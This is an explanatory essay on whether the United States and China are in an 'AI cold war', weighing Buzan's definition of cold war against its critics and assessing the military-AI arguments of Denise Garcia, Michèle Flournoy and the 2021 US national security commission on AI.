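# Is an AI cold war under way between the great powers?

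## What "AI cold war" means and what would count as one

"AI cold war" is a name for the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers also include Russia. The name borrows from the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to about 1990. Both powers had nuclear weapons, each led an alliance, and each hoped the other's economic system would fail. They armed against each other and backed opposite sides in smaller countries' wars, but never went to war with each other. Scholars who believe something similar has happened since call the US-Soviet conflict the First Cold War.

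People use "AI cold war" to mean different things, and whether they would say one is under way depends largely on which meaning they have in mind. Some mean that the US and Chinese governments care so much about who builds the most capable AI that they would fight over it. Others mean only that the two governments are on bad terms and that AI is one of their disputes. Many use the phrase mainly to criticize how others use it.

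### How the phrase came about

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for AI. In DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), the council calls AI "a new focus of international competition". China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, have some of its AI lead the world by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The council wanted civilian and military researchers to share results, and it mentions national security repeatedly, but it also writes at length about hospitals, pensions, courts and an ageing population. It admits that China was behind and lacked high-end chips, original results in basic theory and enough top researchers. Overall, it is an industrial plan for catching up and then leading, with defence as one of several reasons.

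That same year Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) cites this remark along with the view of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that the United States needed a national strategy for AI, as it had once needed one for space.

The phrase goes back to October 2018, when Nicholas Thompson, then editor of Wired, and the political-risk consultant Ian Bremmer published an essay in the magazine called "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All". They dated the contest from China's 2017 plan. They accepted that AI was helping the Chinese government tighten its hold on the country, but warned that an American cold-war strategy would be dangerous for the United States as well. They wanted the two countries to work together on standards for privacy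 and ethical use.

They had not invented the mood. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents, quote Thompson and Bremmer's own remark that talk of a "new cold war arms race" over AI was all over the American media by the middle of 2018. Nor did everyone have China in mind. In The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence is the weapon of the next Cold War* the rival is Russia, and software takes the place that nuclear missiles had in the 1980s. (He and Heeks left out publications about Russia, so their review cannot show how common that version was.)

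For some years American officials mostly avoided cold-war language about China, and so did Beijing. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted this and predicted that it would make no difference, because the media and the public decide which phrases catch on. That prediction looks right, since in July 2026 a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates ran an article headlined *Are the US and China entering an AI Cold War?* (Combs, 2026), which reported a software executive's worry that companies might be caught in the middle.

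Two months later, the term came from China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow itself down. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, and headline writers summarized its complaint as "a Cold War script" (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and "a Cold War tactic" (TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*). Qi (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, then quoted Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate share the aim of containing China.

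He and Heeks document that Chinese officials have long accused Washington of a "cold war mentality" whenever it cuts off technology, while also rejecting talk of a new cold war as a smear. Neither the accusation nor the rejection is much evidence about whether a cold war exists.

### Why chips and models matter to states

Most of the AI that governments worry about consists of large models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, computers adjust these numbers while processing enormous amounts of text, images or code. The same model can write software, translate intercepted messages, look for weak points in a computer network or help a hospital read scans, and nobody has to build a separate military version. He and Heeks find that most arguments for treating AI as a security matter rest on this "dual-use" character and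 on the difficulty of keeping software inside a border.

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can design them, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Anyone who has a model can copy it in minutes, but a chip factory takes years to build. A government can therefore hold a rival back most easily by restricting chips through *export controls*, which are legal bans or licence requirements on selling specified goods or technology abroad. Models are harder to keep from a rival. Some companies release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and a rival can also use *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Superintelligence* would be AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and a minister who expects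 it within a few years will see chip exports very differently from one who expects better chatbots.

### Buzan's definition

The most careful attempt to say what a cold war is, as opposed to what the First one was like, comes from Barry Buzan, an emeritus professor of international relations at the London School of Economics. Buzan (2024), in *A new cold war?*, argued for treating it as a general category, a kind of war alongside hot war. He restated the definition in a later report, Buzan (2026), in *A Third Cold War*, and it has two conditions:

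1. Great powers have political differences that they see as worth fighting about.
2. They hold back from open war because they fear that weapons of mass destruction leave nobody a rational prospect of victory.

If fear no longer stops the great powers from fighting each other directly, the cold war becomes a hot war. If they no longer think their differences are worth a fight, it becomes a *cold peace*, in which they still distrust each other and compete but do not wage war through third countries or sabotage each other's infrastructure. This definition also implies that there were no cold wars before the twentieth century, because the weapons that create this fear did not exist.

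The first condition is hard to check, because nobody can look inside a government and see what it thinks worth fighting about, and the second condition suppresses the fighting that would settle the matter. Buzan's account of cold peace helps, because an observer can look for the things he says it lacks. One is proxy war. Another is what he calls half-proxy war, in which a great power fights a country that another great power is backing, as the United States did in Vietnam and Russia has done in Ukraine. In the interview *Barry Buzan*, he told Kot that a mark of the present period is "infrastructure war", in which states attack each other's physical or social systems while staying below the level that would provoke a military reply. Nobody knows how far such attacks can go before they provoke one.

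On this definition, the First Cold War ended between 1989 and 1991, and a cold peace followed until 2014. Buzan dates the start of a Second Cold War to Russia's attack on Ukraine that year. Within a few years, the rivalry between the United States and China had become the larger part of it. After Russia's second attack in 2022, the two sides were the West, with Japan and South Korea, and a partnership of China and Russia. Ideology mattered less than in the First Cold War, since every great power had by then adopted some form of capitalism, and China and the West depended heavily on trade with each other.

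Buzan argues that a Third Cold War then began in 2025. In the first year of his second term, Donald Trump put tariffs on allies and enemies, cast doubt on NATO's promise of mutual defence, threatened Denmark over Greenland and Canada over its independence, and took a mild view of Russia. The West was no longer a single bloc. Buzan calls the new pattern "multialignment", a term for India's foreign policy that he thinks now fits most great powers. Each deals with the others opportunistically, case by case, and none can count on a stable coalition. He thinks Washington still regards China as a rival to contain but will also bargain with it.

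Someone could accept Buzan's definition and count one cold war since 2014 where he counts two, because neither of his two conditions concerns alliances and he says himself that the condition of cold war has been continuous since then. The numbering is not standard anyway. Halliday, in *The Ends of Cold War*, uses "Second Cold War" for the tense years between the late 1970s and 1988. The break of 2025 does matter for the popular picture of an American AI bloc facing a Chinese one. If Buzan is right about the alignments, there can be a cold war today without such blocs.

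His 2026 report also does not mention AI. If it is right, it supports the claim that the great powers are in a cold war, but on its own it doesn't justify calling that an AI cold war.

### Those who keep the name for one conflict

Buzan began defending the general concept because historians at a workshop in Princeton objected to his use of the phrase "Second Cold War". One of them, Arne Westad of Yale, has since written a book out of what he calls "sheer irritation" with the comparison. In a podcast interview, Stimson Center's *Arne Westad* (2026), he objects that today's world has several great powers where the First Cold War had two, that they all belong to one economic system, and that ideology does not drive their actions in the way it once did.

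Westad prefers to compare the present with the decades before 1914. In his comparison, the United States resembles Britain then, a leading power whose public has come to feel that the country gets too little from the international system it built. China resembles imperial Germany, which rose within a generation and tied itself to a declining neighbour (Austria-Hungary then, Russia now). Governments before 1914 believed they could win a small war without starting a large one, and Westad fears that Chinese leaders may come to think the same about Taiwan. When his interviewer, Peter Slezkine, suggested that the wars of the last five years have stayed remarkably regional, Westad replied that the Balkan Wars and the Boer War had too, before regional conflicts merged into a general war in the summer of 1914.

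Nuclear weapons are the large difference between 1914 and now, and Buzan bases his whole concept on them. He told Kot that historical events are never identical, so pointing out that the present differs from 1947 in some respects proves very little. A concept that fits only one case can't be used for comparison. He is right, but this doesn't answer Westad's more practical point that leaders who have the wrong precedent in mind will look for the wrong dangers.

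A 2022 opinion piece at E-International Relations makes a sharper objection to the term "cold war". It accepts "cold", because the great powers still recognise that nuclear weapons make general war insane, but rejects "war". Between 1945 and 1991, it argues, each side held a universal ideology incompatible with the other's, so neither could regard the job as done while the other survived. Russia now preaches no such ideology, and China trades with everyone and has no interest in leading a world revolution. Their differences with the United States are real, as were those among Britain, Russia and Germany around 1900, but not irreconcilable.

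So this critic and Buzan agree on what makes a conflict "cold" but disagree on what makes it a "war". For Buzan, any dispute the powers think worth fighting over is enough, including one over a border or an island. The critic requires a struggle that cannot end while the opponent exists. Buzan's test is more useful here, because states have gone to war over much less than the future of mankind, and a dispute between nuclear powers over an island would be just as dangerous without an ideological rivalry behind it.

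Others object to the analogy more for its consequences than for its history. Chandler and McGregor (2021), in *Are the U.S. and China engaged in a 'Cold War'?*, report that Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former defence official, called it "lazy and potentially dangerous". The United States had almost no economic or social ties with the Soviet Union but has a great many with China, so containment is a poor fit. Chandler and McGregor add that the Soviet economy never exceeded about 40 per cent of American output, while China's was roughly 70 per cent in 2021. This difference weakens the comparison but gives little reason to doubt the rivalry. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago, writing in the same season, thought that a second cold war had already begun and was more likely than the first to become a shooting war.

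In a 2021 essay, whose opening appears on RealClearWorld as *The New Cold War*, the historians Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis ask whether the world is entering a new cold war and answer "yes and no". They say yes if the term means a long international rivalry that may or may not lead to open war, and no if it means *the* Cold War, which had particular adversaries, dates and issues. The distinction is sensible, and many people have taken it as permission to use the lower-case term freely. But that term is much broader than Buzan's, since Brands and Gaddis think cold wars are "as old as history itself" and he thinks there were none before nuclear weapons. Under the broader meaning, the United States and China easily qualify whatever the facts about AI, as would nearly any two countries that stay rivals for a few decades. Buzan's definition is more useful because evidence could show that a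 rivalry doesn't meet it.

*Decoding the New Cold War* (Klimentov, Leoni and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why these writers often argue about different things. Some treat a new cold war as an analogy with the first, some as a general concept, and some as a historical process that never really stopped in 1989. Westad attacks the analogy, while Buzan can accept nearly all the differences Westad sees between the first Cold War and today and still defend the concept.

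### A race, an arms race and a cold war

"AI race", "AI arms race" and "AI cold war" mean different things, though the press often uses them interchangeably. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

An *AI race* is competition to lead in AI, whether for profit, prestige or power. The competitors don't have to be enemies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, race each other from offices in the same city. Calling competition between countries a race also implies that they share a goal, which is doubtful. In the June 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Ryan Hass and two guests discuss why the American and Chinese approaches to AI differ.

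An *arms race* is a build-up of weapons in which each side arms faster because the other does. Two armies that buy large amounts of AI for reasons of their own are not in an arms race. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), an early article from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that AI is software with countless uses, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a battleship. It therefore forecast many arms races among many countries rather than a single one between the United States and China.

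A cold war is a relationship between powers, and arming is only one of the things they may do in it. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, and the result was war, but they had not been in a cold war in Buzan's sense. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting their missiles in the 1970s and still remained in the First Cold War.

He and Heeks add that moving from "race" to "arms race" or "cold war" changes the politics of the subject. A race is something to win or lose, but talk of a cold war also presents AI as a threat to national survival, which can make an audience ready to accept exceptional measures (scholars call this *securitisation*). Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* was already warning in Trump's first term, when such talk was new, that cold-war and arms-race comparisons had hidden more than they explained.

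### Three claims under one name

Much of the confusion goes away once the claims that share the phrase have names of their own.

In a **cold war over AI**, the powers would be fighting over leadership in AI itself. Anyone who takes Putin's remark literally, or who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its first owner will dominate everyone else, has a reason to believe this. It is a strong claim, and supporting it would require evidence that governments treat a rival's lead in AI as something to prevent by force if necessary, and not just as a commercial worry or a reason to spend more.

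**A wider cold war in which AI is one field.** On this view, issues such as Taiwan or Ukraine divide the powers, and AI matters because it affects who would prevail. Space played this role in the First Cold War. Both superpowers spent fortunes on reaching the Moon, though neither would have gone to war over it, and the rockets also had military uses. This is a weaker claim, because it requires only that a cold war exist on other grounds and that the governments treat AI as part of it.

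**A story about either.** The story that an AI cold war is under way has effects whether or not it is true. Bryson and Malikova (2021), in *Is There an AI Cold War?*, describe its simplest form, in which two countries are in a contest too important for anyone else to ignore, and the rest of the world can do little except choose a side. They accept that parts of the story rest on genuine security concerns, but they find little evidence that the world is so neatly split. Much of the best-known writing is about how to respond to this story. Denise Garcia, a political scientist, called in 2021 for an end to the emerging AI cold war, and in 2023 Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, argued that the American military should adopt AI.

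It is easy to confuse these. A ban on selling chips to China shows that Washington treats AI as a field of rivalry, but not that it would go to war to stay ahead. A senator's speech about winning the AI cold war is good evidence that the story is being told and weak evidence for anything else. Such talk can also help bring about a cold war, if each government takes the other's talk as preparation and prepares in turn. Buzan admits that his own labels carry this risk, but he thinks it is worth taking to understand what kind of world order exists. That is a fair defence of a definition as strict as his, but it would be a poor defence of a headline that uses the term loosely.

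### What the evidence must show

Kot and Smith (2025), in *Theme Section Introduction*, see a likeness to the First Cold War because two superpowers disagree deeply and their nuclear arsenals keep them from fighting. This is close to Buzan's two conditions. People also associate cold wars with arms build-ups, embargoes, blocs and rival ideologies because they remember the First Cold War, but a cold war could lack some of these.

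| What to look for | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes worth fighting over (Buzan's first condition) | Governments prepare to use force over the dispute, fight through other countries, or sabotage each other's infrastructure | They treat the dispute as a matter for commerce and bargaining |
| Restraint from fear of weapons of mass destruction (Buzan's second condition) | Leaders avoid direct clashes because a clash could turn nuclear | They hold back for the sake of trade, or because they see nothing to fight about |
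| Arms race | Each side speeds up its military AI in answer to the other | Each buys what it wants at its own pace |
| Economic denial | Governments withhold chips, minerals or models to weaken the rival, and accept losses of their own to do it | They trade the restrictions away when a good enough deal comes along |
| Rival camps | Other countries must take one side's chips, models and rules | They buy from both sides or build their own |
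| Ideological contest | Each side promotes its own way of governing with AI and regards the other's as a danger | The two systems differ, but the difference changes little in what either does |

Only Buzan's conditions are necessary for a cold war. A rivalry with embargoes, opposing camps and heavy military spending could still be a cold peace if neither side thought the dispute worth a war. A cold war can also include heavy trade, as the Second Cold War in Buzan's count did, and negotiations, which Washington and Moscow held through most of the First.

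A cold war over AI meets the condition about stakes only if the powers think AI leadership itself is worth fighting for. If they would fight over Taiwan rather than AI leadership, that is evidence of a wider cold war, in which AI matters only to the extent that generals and ministers on both sides think it would decide the outcome.

Restraint is the hardest item to judge, because peace looks the same whatever causes it. The United States and China have not fought an open war with each other since the Korean War ended in 1953. Fear of nuclear weapons would explain that, and so would a shared view that no dispute between them has been worth even a conventional war. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at what the two governments plan for and what they say they would not tolerate.

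## What Garcia and Flournoy argued

Neither Denise Garcia nor Michèle Flournoy quite wrote that the great powers are already in conflict over AI, though writers on AI and war often cite them as saying so. Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, warned in 2021 of an arms race that she thought the United States could still prevent. Flournoy, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Barack Obama, wrote in 2023 that the American military had begun using AI and should go faster. Garcia attacked an official report that Flournoy borrowed from.

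### What the 2021 commission recommended

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair. In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, the commissioners start from the convictions that AI will bring enormous power to the countries and companies that use it well, and that America's technological lead is under threat for the first time since the Second World War. They thought China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years.

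Most of their proposals were administrative and expensive. They wanted the Pentagon to be ready for AI by 2025, which meant shared data systems, staff who understood software, faster purchasing, and giving up weapons ill-suited to this kind of war. They wanted the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It would also stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, work with allies to tighten export controls, and let in more skilled immigrants. A new council under the vice-president would oversee the strategy.

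In the chapter summary *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the NSCAI commissioners judged that a well-tested autonomous weapon can comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorises its use, and that the Pentagon's existing procedures can ensure this. They saw little evidence that America's rivals had equally strict procedures. They opposed a global ban, partly because any Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", as The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021) quotes them. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, they also thought a treaty would deny the United States and its allies the benefit of such weapons.

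The same commissioners wanted the United States to declare that only humans may order the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. They admitted that nobody could verify such a promise, but argued that it might still help because a government has less reason to automate its own nuclear launch if it is confident that others haven't automated theirs. They dismissed an unverifiable promise on autonomous weapons but accepted this one, presumably because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war, whereas most generals would like a better drone whatever the enemy does.

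They also wanted regular talks with China on how AI might make a crisis worse, something Beijing had resisted for nearly a decade. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* lists a further proposal for a US-China dialogue on science and technology. The commission's critics mostly focused on the parts of its plan other than diplomacy. Dastin and Dave (2021) reported in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* that when a draft appeared in January 2021, Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that the focus on matching Chinese and Russian investment "only serves to encourage arms races".

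### Garcia's argument

Garcia developed that complaint two months later. Garcia (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Wars*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, accuses the commission of copying a Cold War strategy that had failed at monstrous expense. Her argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The commission tells the United States to embrace competition in AI, and some of its recommendations could lead to an AI arms race.
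2. The same ideas of competing and racing led to 70,000 nuclear weapons during the First Cold War. They were costly and unusable, and states later dismantled most of them.
3. Pursuing new weapons takes money and attention away from preventing pandemics and climate disasters.
4. No machine should decide to take a human life, because a machine cannot be culpable, and a race to build such machines would destabilise international security.
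5. International law can prevent this, and most countries want it to.

Garcia concludes that the United States should stop preparing to race and lead efforts to set rules on AI in war. Garcia takes those rules from a 2015 open letter in which about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Garcia puts the cost of the pandemic at $10 trillion for 2020–21 and counts 704 climate disasters in the United States since 1990, more than in any other country. These figures show that disease and climate are expensive, but not that AI takes money from work on them. The commission's $32 billion a year is about 0.3 per cent of $10 trillion, and it was meant for civilian research, which could well include vaccines or flood forecasting. The commissioners also cite COVID-19 and climate change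 as reasons to widen the idea of national security. Garcia's point about attention is stronger, because governments do neglect slow problems when they feel threatened by a rival, but she offers no evidence that this has happened here.

The second premise mixes a fact with a judgement. Garcia counted 13,410 remaining warheads, about a fifth of the 70,000, so governments plainly came to think that they had built far too many. But the claim that the weapons brought no security is a judgement. Buzan's whole definition of a cold war depends on fear of such weapons preventing open war. Garcia writes that the years since 1945 have been "the most prolonged peace the world has seen", and credits international law and American support for it. Someone who believes in nuclear deterrence would credit the bombs. Garcia doesn't have to win that argument, because one can think that nuclear weapons prevented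 a third world war and also that a small fraction of 70,000 would have been enough.

Her book *The AI Military Race* came out in 2023. It is more specific about the danger and much more ambitious about the remedy. The use of AI by armed forces is not the problem in itself, she writes in a passage that Global Policy's *Book Review* quotes. What she objects to is "the delegation of decisions to target and to kill" to an algorithm. Her remedy is what she calls common good governance, in which governments, scientists, campaigners and international bodies together create things that benefit all peoples, such as a protected ozone layer. In the concluding chapter, Garcia (2023), in *A global framework to govern military AI*, lays out three pillars for it:

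- a norm that AI is for peaceful uses, with a new treaty on autonomous weapons
- precaution, including an assessment of whether military AI could make relations between the powers less stable
- lessons from earlier cooperation over the oceans, Antarctica, outer space and nuclear tests, and from earlier bans on methods of warfare.

Garcia sat on an international panel on regulating autonomous weapons from 2017 to 2022, and Northeastern University describes her book as partly a participant's account of a decade of diplomacy. Allison Pytlak, who had served on the steering committee of the campaign for a ban, reviewed it for Global Policy. She found the case compelling but thought the focus on autonomous weapons might disappoint readers who want a wider account of how armies use AI. This focus is a limitation because software that recommends targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous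 weapon, and a treaty against autonomous weapons might not cover it.

In an interview for Northeastern Global News' *Military AI* (2023), Garcia explained why she doesn't accept the American answer of rigorous testing. It "looks good on paper", she said, but algorithms are unlikely to cope with the complexity of a real war. She also said that the laws of war assume a court can hold a human responsible, and that it isn't clear who that would be when software has chosen the target.

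Garcia's reputation as a witness to an AI cold war probably comes mostly from her May 2021 column in Nature, "Stop the emerging AI cold war". In their literature review, He and Heeks place it among the works that affirm an AI cold war, because Garcia says that a race to militarise AI "is gearing up". They also place it among the critics, because she warns that militarising AI draws resources away from nearer dangers such as extreme weather, and argues that countries need to cooperate on the ethical regulation of AI. Both readings are reasonable, but a race that is gearing up is not yet a cold war. Garcia's Toda essay is just as tentative, since she discusses how "to avert" an AI arms race, which implies that it hasn't happened yet.

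She has since become more definite. Garcia (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, treats the AI military race as a fact and says that the race to put AI into command systems is accelerating. Her claim is still about an arms race rather than a cold war. Her main example is decision-support systems, software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to a commander. She accepts that these systems may bring faster responses and fewer casualties, but she worries that each military adopts them for fear of falling behind, and that governments keep their AI so secret that rivals assume the worst. Political scientists call this a *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

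### Flournoy's argument

Flournoy (2023), in *AI Is Already at War*, an article in Foreign Affairs, opens with a training exercise. Soldiers creep up to a house and toss a small drone through the window. It flies itself from room to room and sends video to the commander's tablet, so that they go in knowing which rooms are empty, where the family is sleeping and where their target is. The argument that follows has six premises:

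1. American forces and intelligence agencies already use AI, and it helps them.
2. Nobody can stop American progress in AI, because the mathematics is everywhere, many people have the skills, and curiosity and profit are powerful motives.
3. China is working hard to overtake the United States, especially in military AI, and may accept fewer ethical limits.
4. The first military to build AI into its operations at scale will gain advantages that compound.
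5. If the United States loses its military superiority, its own interests, its allies and the international order all suffer.
6. Carelessly used AI could kill American soldiers or civilians, and a bad failure would turn troops and politicians against it.

Therefore the Pentagon should adopt AI faster, test it strictly, and seek talks with its potential enemies, above all China.

By Flournoy's account, AI was already in use in 2023 mostly for desk work, although her article's title suggests more fighting. The air force was using it to work out how an extra squadron of F-35 fighters would affect its budget, staffing and bases. Other programs predicted when ships and jets would need maintenance, or searched thousands of hours of video for tanks and missiles. AI also helped analysts foresee Russia's invasion of Ukraine months in advance, she writes. The main exception is the drone from the exercise,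 which soldiers have used in real operations.

Combat comes mostly in the parts about the future. A fighter pilot might send a swarm of drones to confuse an enemy's radar, and a submarine commander might use unmanned craft to hunt for mines. Flournoy even imagines a language model that has read everything Xi Jinping has written or said, so that analysts could ask it when he would use force against Taiwan. (She adds that it would have to cite its sources and not make things up.)

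So "already at war" means that soldiers and spies already use AI. Flournoy mentions the First Cold War to point out that Washington had far more experts on the enemy's leaders then than it has on China's today, and as a precedent for talking to an adversary. She does not claim that a second one has begun. She does write of a "race for technological supremacy", and she wants the United States to be ready for a war over Taiwan. China would be fighting close to home, while American forces would arrive from far away in smaller numbers, and she thinks large numbers of cheap drones could make up some of the difference. Her argument fits a wider rivalry in which AI is one field much better than a conflict over AI itself.

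Flournoy discloses that she was an adviser to Shield AI, which designed the drone, and is an adviser to Rhombus Power, whose software helps US Strategic Command detect movements of nuclear-armed missiles. *How Will Artificial Intelligence Transform the Military?* (2023), a Foreign Affairs podcast summary, introduces her as co-founder and managing partner of WestExec Advisors, a consulting company. These ties do not make her examples false, but two of the most striking come from firms she has advised, and outsiders cannot check how well the missile tracking works.

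The researchers she is answering wanted a pause in the development of AI, but her conclusion is about the Pentagon's adoption of it. Laboratories could stop training larger models for a year while the air force kept installing existing ones. Her reasons for calling a pause impossible concern only ideas, people and motives. She leaves out chips, which are scarce and come from very few factories. A government could in principle ration them, so "impossible" is too strong, though a pause would be very hard to arrange.

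Flournoy warns against adopting military AI hastily. She wants companies that sell AI to the Pentagon to reveal where their training data came from. She also wants models whose behaviour users can explain, more money for safety research, and public statements about what the military will not use AI to do. Her reasons are partly practical. After the first battlefield disaster, soldiers would stop trusting the systems and Congress might ban them, so skipping tests would slow adoption in the long run.

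### Whether speed brings safety

Flournoy and Garcia fear much the same things. Both point out that a system may fail when it meets a situation unlike its training, and that an enemy can feed it false data. Flournoy gives the example of a weapon tricked into attacking a civilian vehicle that it mistakes for a military one. Both treat nuclear weapons as a special case. Flournoy reports that the Pentagon has forbidden AI in its nuclear command-and-control systems and urged other nuclear powers to do the same.

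They also both want rules with penalties for violations. Garcia complains that the existing voluntary principles carry none. Flournoy proposes sanctions, criminal indictments and, in extreme cases, military action against states that violate AI norms and do harm.

Flournoy and Garcia disagree about who should take part in talks. Flournoy wants Washington to find ways to discuss AI with Beijing, as it once discussed nuclear weapons with Moscow. Garcia puts more hope in the United Nations and in coalitions of smaller states. She notes that 164 states voted for a first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and that 165 voted for a resolution on military AI in November 2024, with two against. But she concedes that the major military powers might not accept a treaty made in the General Assembly, and a treaty without them would do little about the race that worries her.

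Garcia and Flournoy disagree mainly about the speed of military decisions. Flournoy thinks a military that sees more and decides faster than its enemies will keep the United States and its allies safe. Garcia thinks faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and push rivals to speed up as well.

Missile tracking is the clearest case. Flournoy credits AI with helping to warn of missile movements that often went undetected in the past. Garcia lists the loss of "second-strike confidence" among the gravest dangers of military AI. A second strike is retaliation after a nuclear attack, and mobile missiles make it possible because they are hard to find. If AI makes them easy to find, their owner may fear losing them all in a surprise attack and, in a crisis, feel that it has to fire first. Flournoy describes only the benefit to the side doing the tracking. Better detection can calm that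 side by making false alarms less likely, but its effect on the other side could easily outweigh this benefit.

Flournoy's demands for speed and testing are also in tension. A commander who accepts her fourth premise, and so thinks that whoever comes second may never catch up, will be tempted to choose speed when there is time for only one. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, denied that there was an AI arms race, but warned that belief in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

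Even good testing may not help as much as she hopes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a survey of the literature, describes a mathematical model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues. In the model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Races between closely matched competitors are also particularly dangerous in the model.

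In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI with human-level abilities across all domains) could strengthen strategic stability. She goes further than Flournoy, who calls the stakes of racing ahead without precautions "unacceptably high". The Pentagon has taken up the half of Flournoy's advice that concerns speed. Quaranto quotes the plan for an "AI-first" fighting force that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced in January 2026.

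### Does the nuclear comparison fit a civilian technology?

Garcia's second premise holds only if racing in AI resembles racing in warheads. Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age, and found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. Unlike a warhead, which is only a weapon, AI is a *general-purpose technology* with uses throughout the economy, like electricity. Critics of the comparison add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop much of it, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Garcia accepted part of this in 2025, when she wrote that private firms create most military AI and that civilian systems are easy to adapt for war.

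The 70,000 warheads in her argument look absurd because, past a certain number, one more added almost nothing to a country's security, and nobody could use it for anything else. Most spending on AI isn't wasted in that way, because a data centre that never helps to win a war can still process a hospital's scans. The lesson about useless stockpiles therefore applies to autonomous weapons and other purely military systems, but not to the civilian research that the commission wanted to fund.

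But the same difference makes restraint harder. Washington and Moscow could eventually conclude that they had enough warheads and start to reduce them, while nobody knows how much AI would be enough.

Checking compliance is harder too. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that needs a human's permission to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, because the difference is in the software. The commission judged in 2021 that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was technically unverifiable and asked for research into ways to verify it. This is a serious problem for Garcia's treaty, even if she is right about the First Cold War.

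Garcia's book offers better precedents than nuclear weapons. States have banned chemical weapons while allowing a vast civilian chemical industry. Garcia wants a similar ban for AI, which would prohibit one use and leave the rest alone. Her proposal doesn't depend on AI resembling nuclear weapons. It would still be harder to enforce than the chemical weapons ban, because inspectors at a chemical plant can look for physical substances.

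Others defend the nuclear comparison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adopts it partly because advances in military AI may pose risks on a similar scale, and partly because people in AI already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. The second reason makes the comparison convenient without showing that it is accurate. Hatz defends it better by arguing that the nuclear record can be useful as a set of warnings about what fails.

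One such warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activity. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

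That history is a problem for Garcia because it suggests that serious limits came after a race, not instead of one. It is just as much a problem for Flournoy, because if the United States secures military superiority through AI before offering China rules, Beijing may well see the offer as another Baruch Plan.

### Do first adopters keep their lead?

Most of the urgency in Flournoy's article comes from her fourth premise, that whichever military first masters the use of AI "will reap exponential advances". She compares this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The commissioners had written in 2021 that advances in AI "build on themselves" and give significant advantages to whoever moves first.

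The comparison doesn't support her argument. Moore's law describes progress across a whole industry, not who leads it. Intel, which Gordon Moore co-founded, led the industry for decades and then fell behind TSMC.

The benefits she lists also don't explain why a lead would last. A rival that adopts AI later also gets faster decisions, better information, tougher networks and drone swarms. A lead would compound only if using AI produced something (perhaps data from real operations, or experienced officers) that made the next system better and that a latecomer could not buy, copy or steal. Such an advantage may exist, but Flournoy doesn't identify one.

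Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, use the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change military power broadly and slowly. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came after they reorganised to give each machine its own motor. Militaries also took decades to electrify, and those that gained most could draw on strong civilian industries. In 1904 the Russian military pioneered an important use of electricity, electronic countermeasures in combat, but it still fell behind Britain because Russia had little electrical industry. Russian electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

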